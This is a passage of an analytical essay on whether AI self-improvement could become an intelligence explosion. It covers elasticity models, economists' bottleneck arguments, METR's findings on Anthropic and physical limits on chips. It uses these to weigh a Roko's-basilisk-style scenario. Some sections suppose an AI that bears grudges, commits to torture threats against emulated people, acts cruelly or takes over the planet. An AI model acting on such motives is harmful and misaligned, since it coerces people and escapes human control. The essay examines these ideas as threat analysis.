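Step 3 mostly follows from the first two, and Chalmers (2010) fills in the reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. A weakness is that Good compares the machine with individual people. Thousands of people work on an AI, and together they may still be better designers than the machine.

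The word "unquestionably" in step 4 goes beyond the premises. We can know that a machine can design a better one without knowing how much better it will be. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent, that successor designs one 5 percent more intelligent than itself, the next adds 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. If each machine added 10 percent instead, the 49th successor would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine.

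Good's argument therefore needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers finds this fairly plausible. He argues that the difference between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance.

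The thesis still leaves out how long each generation takes to design. If each generation was 10 percent more intelligent than the last but took twice as long to design, starting with one year, ten generations would take 1,023 years and make the machines only 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers expects design times to shrink instead, because the designers would run on ever faster hardware. He quotes an early argument by Yudkowsky that assumes AIs need two years of work, as they experience it, to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the AIs now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would end this well before infinity. The AIs would also have to wait for builders to finish the next chip factory, however fast they could think.

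Chalmers adds two other kinds of obstacle. An AI that kept improving at programming might not become better at science or war. People or AIs might also choose not to build something smarter even if they could, and Chalmers considers this the most likely obstacle. For example, an AI might realise that creating a successor was against its own interests.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats self-improvement as a kind of investment. An AI can use its thinking to find better algorithms or get more computing power, which then let it think better. He compares this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Whether such a reaction continues depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor, k reached 1.0006, and the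 number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. In a nuclear explosion, k might be 2.3.

Yudkowsky describes a similar range of possibilities for AI. In the "fizzle", each further improvement takes exponentially more computation, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one. In the "combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth until the economy doubles in size every few months. In the "explosion", one AI improves itself so fast that it soon far surpasses everyone else.

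Yudkowsky's case for the explosion starts with evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took for the previous step. He also points out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. These points are suggestive, but the first is about how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which may differ from how hard it is for a mind to improve itself. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands thinking well enough to make the kind of calculation Fermi made about uranium.

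### A model with one loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what one would have to measure. Its simplest model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when researchers learn to train an equally capable AI with half the computation. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

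Suppose the number of researchers stays the same. Past progress may give them better tools, but it also uses up the easy ideas. The model combines both effects in one elasticity, ε, which is the percentage by which new progress per year changes when A rises by 1 percent. If ε is constant, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\varepsilon}, \quad \text{so the growth rate is} \quad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\varepsilon - 1},$$

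where c is a constant that depends on the number of researchers. If ε is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress fades. If ε is exactly 1, the growth rate never changes, so A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If ε is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and progress accelerates. Solving the equation shows that each doubling of A takes 2<sup>1−ε</sup> times as long as the previous one. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

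| ε | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |

When ε is 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 41 months. This is called hyperbolic growth. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion is also hyperbolic. Intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

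Thorstad objects that an intelligence explosion requires such growth to last, and growth this fast often slows down. World population may have grown hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion therefore has to show that progress will keep accelerating while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, not only that it is accelerating now.

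### Adding AI researchers

According to Cunningham and colleagues, this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and studies of software have found the same. The case for acceleration depends on a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI models more capable and the models then help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities. Progress accelerates if the two loops together exceed 1:

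$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{algorithms} \to \text{capability}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability} \to \text{progress}} > 1.$$

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in A makes models 0.8 percent more capable, and models that are 1 percent more capable speed up new progress by 0.5 percent. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.9, so growth still slows. If models take over more of the research and that speedup rises to 0.75 percent, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates.

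The effect of crossing the threshold would look modest at first. If the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases, A grows a thousandfold in about 14 years when the total is 0.9 and in 7.5 years when it is 1.1. The next thousandfold increase takes 28 years at 0.9 and less than four at 1.1.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and also warns that more money and researchers can produce fast progress without a strong loop, and that a loop that has just crossed the threshold can look like ordinary progress. Rising test scores therefore can't show whether AI has crossed it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that it hasn't yet, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

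### Four things people run together

| Term | Meaning | What might still not happen |
|---|---|---|
| automated research | AI can improve AI at least as well as human researchers do, at the same cost | progress may not speed up |
| self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips | the acceleration may be slow, or may soon stop |
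| intelligence explosion | AI capability rises very rapidly by feeding on itself | the AI may not become good at everything |
| superintelligence | an AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking | the AI may not have got there quickly or by improving itself |

Good inferred an explosion directly from automated research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short. Acceleration also doesn't require full automation, because the two loops can exceed 1 while people still do part of the work.

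The word "explosion" is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration produces this if the total elasticity stays at, say, 1.1, but not if it falls towards 1 quickly enough. In everyday speech, an explosion only has to be fast. The number of neutrons in a nuclear bomb grows only exponentially, as A does when the elasticity is exactly 1, but it doubles in a tiny fraction of a second. In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that not much had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion", but by November he was treating the explosion as something that might never happen.

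Many people also expect superintelligence to arrive soon after AI automates its own research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls this almost the default story of AI progress, and disputes it. An AI could become superb at improving algorithms, where a computer can check each result, but remain mediocre at politics or medicine, where it has to learn slowly from experience with the world. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, although a narrow system might discover a way of learning that made it broadly capable. The torture scenario needs an AI that is good at more than designing AI, because it also has to scan brains and keep control of its computers.

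Superintelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes four routes to it from an AI about as intelligent as a typical person. AI systems could improve themselves, but developers could also build bigger versions of existing systems, discover a new kind of AI, or combine many AIs into a capable group. By the report's definition, a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

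Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips improve 1.5-fold, investment in them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplied together and rounded down, these gains increase the computing power effectively available to AI about tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold if the trend lasted a decade. They acknowledge that each figure is uncertain and that this kind of growth usually levels off into an S-shaped curve. But even a few more years of it would bring large changes, whether or not AI had begun speeding up its own progress.

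### What the torture scenario needs

The scenario requires an AI with a certain level of power, but how quickly it got there makes little difference. Suppose an AI needs a million times as much computing power as exists today. The following table shows how long it would take to reach that amount at different rates of growth.

| What grows | Rate | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| chips, investment and algorithms | tenfold a year | 6 years |
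| chips and investment | 3.75-fold a year | 10.5 years |
| computing power at the pace of the present world economy | doubling every 15 years | 300 years |

The second row is more relevant to emulations than the first, because an emulation of Ruth can't take every shortcut that an ordinary AI can. Physical limits would eventually end growth at either of the first two rates, but slower growth could supply the same computing power if it lasted longer.

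Burtsev's simulations illustrate how much feedback can change the date. Without feedback, his imaginary AI field reaches human-level AI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With the strongest feedback he tries, it reaches both within five years. The feedback doesn't raise the highest level AI can reach, which Burtsev fixed in advance. He chose the numbers to show how the model behaves, not to make forecasts.

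If an AI with a grudge and no deadline had scanned Ruth's brain before she died, it could keep the scan until computing was cheap enough to simulate her. At the low estimate of a kilobyte per neuron, the scan would take up 86 terabytes, which fits on a handful of today's hard drives.

Slow progress would, however, protect people who leave no scan behind. Burtsev counts from 2026, so superintelligence arrives in 2031 in his fastest case and in 2122 in his slowest. Someone who read Roko's post at 30 would be 51 in 2031, but by 2122 nearly all of its readers would be dead, and most would probably have left too little behind for a superintelligence to rebuild them. Threats against particular people therefore depend more on the speed of progress than simulations of invented people do.

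An explosion also wouldn't guarantee that the AI could do everything the popular version requires. Genewein and colleagues write that even AI far beyond the human level might never be able to upload human brains or build Dyson spheres. In that case, the AI couldn't emulate anyone, or would have to do without most of the Sun's energy.

In November 2026 Smith argued on Noahpinion that the debate about an explosion may be the wrong debate. He thinks that if an explosion is possible, it will happen. Halving the speed of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He is also not convinced that an explosion would be more dangerous than steady progress, because in three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems too hard for all human mathematicians combined, and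 nobody counts that as an explosion. He expects AI to look like a god within our lifetimes even at the present pace.

Smith is largely right about the power the scenario requires. Even if AI can't improve itself explosively, someone may eventually have the computers to torture emulations. Proof that an explosion will happen would still leave the motive unexplained. Smith's argument is weaker on who will control the AI, and a few years could make a large difference to that.

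### One AI or many

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its closest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable, and it might be able to stop the rival from ever catching up. Cunningham and colleagues warn that during an acceleration, small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power between companies or countries. Muehlhauser (2012) describes a fictional example, the 1966 novel *Colossus*, in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines improves itself until it can take over the planet.

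But fast progress doesn't always produce a single winner, because companies learn from one another. Suppose that at each of two labs, an improvement worth 1 unit leads to further improvements worth 0.7 units at the same lab and 0.4 at the other, which reads its papers and hires its staff. Together the labs can sustain an acceleration, because each unit leads to 1.1 more, but neither could do so alone, because 0.7 is less than 1.

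In Burtsev's simulations, three labs that share ideas freely get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive labs take 6.1 years and drift apart. Openness could therefore speed up the arrival of superintelligence while making it less likely that one lab controls it, though these figures again depend on numbers that Burtsev chose.

It might also be hard to say whether an intelligence explosion had produced one agent or many. Genewein and colleagues point out that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They imagine either one or more huge collectives whose members constantly share what they know, or a market of varied, competing AIs, and they don't say which is more likely. A million copies would be a singleton for most purposes if they had the same goals, but not if they could betray one another.

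An AI with rivals has a reason to threaten torture, for example of simulated people whom another AI wants to protect. A singleton, meaning an AI with no rivals, has nobody left to threaten. The popular version of the basilisk gives its AI the power of a singleton but a motive that makes far more sense for an AI with rivals.

An AI could have rivals at first and none later. While it had rivals, it might bind itself to carry out certain threats. If it then won and had left itself no way to cancel the commitment, it might torture people even though there was nobody left to influence. The slower the AI's rise, the longer it would have a reason to make such commitments. This counts against having many AIs rather than one, though rivals with time to bargain could also agree not to make these threats.

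Rivals matter in a different way if an AI wants suffering for its own sake. Suppose each AI independently has a 1 percent chance of being cruel. If one AI controls everything, there is a 1 percent chance that it is cruel. With 100 equally powerful AIs, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is cruel, but each has only a hundredth of the resources. On average, cruel AIs control 1 percent of the resources in both cases. But with 100 AIs, the others might stop a cruel one if they found out what it was doing and cared enough about its victims to fight it.

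## Economists on diminishing returns and bottlenecks in AI research

An AI that improved quickly would be more likely to outpace its rivals, and more of the people it might want to scan would still be alive. Many economists expect slower improvement than Good did, partly because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Research also needs several inputs, and any of them can become a bottleneck if it is scarce enough to limit output however plentiful the others become.

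### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Companies kept it up only by hiring more researchers, because the progress from a given amount of research halved about every ten years.

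AI has followed a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which algorithms became three times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives a return to research of 1. Although progress was very fast, a lab that stopped expanding would have slowed down.

AI could change this because a lab can copy a program more easily than it can train a physicist. If AIs did all the research, an algorithm twice as efficient would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With a return of 1, keeping up the pace would also take twice as many, so progress would be on the boundary between slowing down and speeding up. But this reasoning leaves out everything research needs besides researchers.

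### A bottleneck with two inputs

Suppose a project at an AI lab takes ten days, five for thinking and programming and five for running experiments on the lab's computers. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half days, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time at all, the project would still take five days. In general, if thinking takes up a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of

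$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k},$$

which can never exceed 1/(1 − s).

A lab might do better than this by using the extra thinking to choose its experiments more carefully, so that it needs fewer. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The next table shows how much faster research would go with more thinking but the same computing power, if the two inputs start out equally important.

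| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (the ten-day project) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

Below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping. Above 1, enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of computers.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same idea to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When machines take over a task, its output becomes cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farming once employed most workers in what are now rich countries but today employs only a few percent, so even an enormous improvement in harvests would add little to total output. Growth then depends on whatever is still hard to improve. The economists also derive conditions under which automation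 makes growth explosive, so they don't treat bottlenecks as inevitable.

Charles Jones calls tasks that hold everything else back "weak links." In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, he and Christopher Tonetti model an economy that gradually automates both production and research. Growth speeds up, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than it would have been without the speed-up. They base the model on past automation, so it would underestimate growth if AI took over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

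In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus searched economic statistics for signs of explosive growth. He reasoned that if computers could easily replace other inputs, productivity growth should be speeding up and a rising share of income should be going to capital owners. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not sped up, and most of his tests came out negative. These tests are weak evidence about AI labs today, because his data ended before large language models existed and a self-improvement loop inside a few companies could become strong long before it affected national statistics.

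In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Robin Hanson argued that most inventions can't speed up the whole economy, because each improves only a small part of it. Machines that could replace human workers would be an exception, since nearly everything requires labour. Hanson therefore thinks AI could make the economy grow far faster. But because useful improvements come from so many places, he has long doubted that one small team's AI could outgrow everyone else, and if he is right, a superintelligence would probably have rivals.

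### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which row of the table describes AI research. They collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs used far more of it per employee.

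The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 2.58. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, labs used 2.58 percent more computing power per employee. If labs can substitute one for the other this easily, a large number of AI researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips.

The second estimate assumes that labs have to test ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. It therefore counts how many of these large experiments a lab can run. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero is the top row of the table, where extra thinking achieves nothing.

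The estimates differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs 100 times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs ten times more. The labs' spending on computing power rose relative to their spending on wages. Under the first method, this means they were switching to something that had become cheaper, while under the second it means they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

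Whitfill and Wu don't say which estimate is right. The first uses better data, but adding model size changed the result, which suggests that it left something out. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that labs always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. But according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if it was equally wrong every year, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could distort both, especially the second.

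The data also come from a period when people did almost all of the research. If AIs could reliably predict the behaviour of a large model from experiments a thousandth of its size, a lab could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same computers. Nobody knows whether AIs will learn to do this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the labour or twice the computing power.

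### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the strength of the whole feedback loop. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They calculate that, without more people or chips, progress can keep speeding up only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

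To estimate the actual figure, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic employees surveyed in 2026 said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

or about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

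This figure is probably too high as an average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI helps as much as getting four hours of work done for every hour on the clock, including hours spent in meetings and thinking as well as programming, and calls this very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Labour is also only one input to research. If it counts for half, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, making everyone four times as productive only doubles the research effort, and the gain per point falls to about 4 percent.

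But an average can hide a rising trend. Gains of 5 percent for each of the first eight points and 13 percent for each of the last eight would also multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold. With that estimate, if research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. If algorithms improved only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would rise to about 18 percent. The calculation is useful for showing what to measure, but we can't use it to say with any confidence which side of the threshold AI is on.

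Naam's claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak refers to the same model, but he is more pessimistic than the economists who built it. He argues that progress requires exponentially more resources and that even AIs doing all the research would face diminishing returns at every step. He also wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, though there was already some evidence against this. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. But it attributed the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new technique can speed up progress for a while without AI doing more of the research.

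The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion closer to Naam's. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their work. They agree that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They fit a model of self-improvement to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. An explosion is still possible, though, if more capable AI brings in enough money to cover the rising costs.

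### More researchers or better ones

A lab that can't build a better AI researcher might run a million copies of the one it has. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that this helps less than many modelers assume. In the experiments he reviews, running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but adds little ability to solve harder ones, and the gains often shrink quickly. He acknowledges that the data are limited.

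*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the related criticism that, in the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper proposes a model that separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Better efficiency is like having more students without giving any of them Radford's judgement.

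Mathematics provides some evidence on the other side. A large swarm of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles this kind of mathematics, with many easy gains available to anyone persistent enough to pursue them. The comparison is stronger for programming tasks that a computer can check quickly than for new ways of training large models, where agents may have to wait for a large experiment to learn whether a method works.

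Data could hold back AI in a similar way. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, keep those whose answers prove correct and train on them. Practice material for a skill like negotiation is much harder to produce, because success may not be clear for years.

### Loops through the rest of the economy

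Most of these objections consider a single feedback loop inside AI labs. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several industries whose discoveries help one another. It assumes that ideas get harder to find in each industry but identifies two ways automation can offset this. Better software can help researchers design better chips, which speed up research on software. Automation also raises economic output, and companies can spend some of the proceeds on more research.

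Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain accelerating progress separately can do so together. Sustaining acceleration requires a combined strength above 1. Suppose the loop within AI research has a strength of 0.7. More capable AI also earns more money, which buys chips. If the chips used for training add 0.2 and those used for experiments add 0.15, the total is 1.05, and progress accelerates.

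In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and automates only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model economy reaches a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, but that limit rises to 100 times if they do only a hundredth. A bottleneck that keeps shrinking may therefore never stop the acceleration.

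The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which hasn't happened. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates that, if it did, there would be about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself. It gives about 65 percent for a loop through better chip designs and 80 percent for one through building more chips. These are rough judgements, but they show that even people who take an explosion seriously consider the software loop the least certain of the three.

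The loops that involve money and chips are also slower, because companies have to build factories and power stations. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Money could also run out. If research spending started at $200 billion a year and tripled annually, it would exceed the world's present output, roughly $120 trillion, within six years. Spending can keep growing that fast only if AI also makes the economy grow enormously, as it does in the simulation.

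### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, the nonprofit where Cunningham works. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals.

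The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

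METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI's contribution.

METR also looked for bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as seeing no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this assessment, and it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

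Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

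METR takes no payment for its work, and according to thezvi, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation. The measurements give better reasons for doubt, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some that METR itself raises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

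Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions another objection from critics, that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this, because a lab can also use extra chips to run experiments and AI agents. If much of the speed-up came from those uses, AI may be helping a great deal while still depending on a growing supply of chips.

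### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what METR's estimate would mean for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
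2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the elasticity of substitution is 1, tripling the pace with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour. For Cotra's whole range, it takes four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. By now, Cotra thinks, researchers may be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

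Anthropic's staff report a figure similar to Cotra's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that those using the best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The match with Cotra's figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

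Cotra's second step depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the ten-day project, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. If METR is right about AI's contribution, and Anthropic didn't achieve it by running far more experiments, then computing power must be less of a bottleneck than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests.

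Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one year of faster progress could mean either that AI raised the pace once, to a level that will last, or that it will keep raising it. Cotra's third step gives some reason to worry even if the pace only holds steady, since that would mean AI's help was still growing. The data don't yet show whether that help will grow fast enough to raise the pace further.

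If every lab doubled its pace, an AI that wanted to emulate Ruth would benefit less than one might expect, because much of the gain would come from better algorithms for training AI, which are mostly useless for emulating a particular brain. The AI would also still have to wait for enough chips, unless AI sped up chip design and production too.

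## Computer scientists on physical and theoretical limits to self-improvement

An AI that designs its own successor still needs chips and electricity. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argues that forecasts of superintelligence leave out this physical side of computation. A processor can work only on data that has reached it, and moving data takes time and energy.

NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but it can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. Suppose it runs a language model with 35 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), each stored in two bytes. To write one token, which is a word or a piece of one, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes. That takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip's processors are idle more than 99 percent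 of the time. Even with faster processors, the model would still write only about 48 tokens a second.

Companies get more out of the chip by handling many conversations at once. With 300 users, the chip reads the weights once for all of them, and the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading, but no single conversation goes any faster. Splitting the model across many chips speeds up each conversation, until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. If arithmetic keeps getting three times as fast every two years and memory only 1.6 times, the gap between them will grow about 23-fold in a decade.

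Dettmers thinks chip designers have used up most of the easy improvements. Many recent gains came from tricks that work only a few times, such as storing each number in fewer bits. A designer who starts with 16 bits can halve that four times before reaching a single bit. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that chips made from ordinary transistors will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, because a transistor can't be smaller than about one silicon atom. At that point a chip would perform between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 32-bit numbers, roughly 1.5 to 15 times as many as an H100. The forecast is based on data from chips released up to 2021 and doesn't cover new kinds of hardware.

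Predicting when computers will reach such limits is hard. In *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reader quotes an older remark by Dettmers, who expected computers to reach hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years" and thought a further hundredfold gain was realistic. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. But much of that growth came from buying more chips, which physical limits on a single chip don't prevent.

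### Power and time

Chip purchases can't keep growing at this pace for long either. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about twice that with its server and cooling, so the world's stock in January 2026, equivalent to 15 million H100s, would need around 20 gigawatts. A thousandfold increase since 2022 is nearly fivefold a year. If that growth continued while chips became 40 percent more efficient each year, AI would need a tenth of the world's electricity in a little over two years and more than all of it within five.

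The International Energy Agency projects that data centres of every kind will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of only 108 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre takes roughly one to three years to build, and a chip factory often takes longer. So unless AI makes construction much faster, growth in computing power has to slow within a few years.

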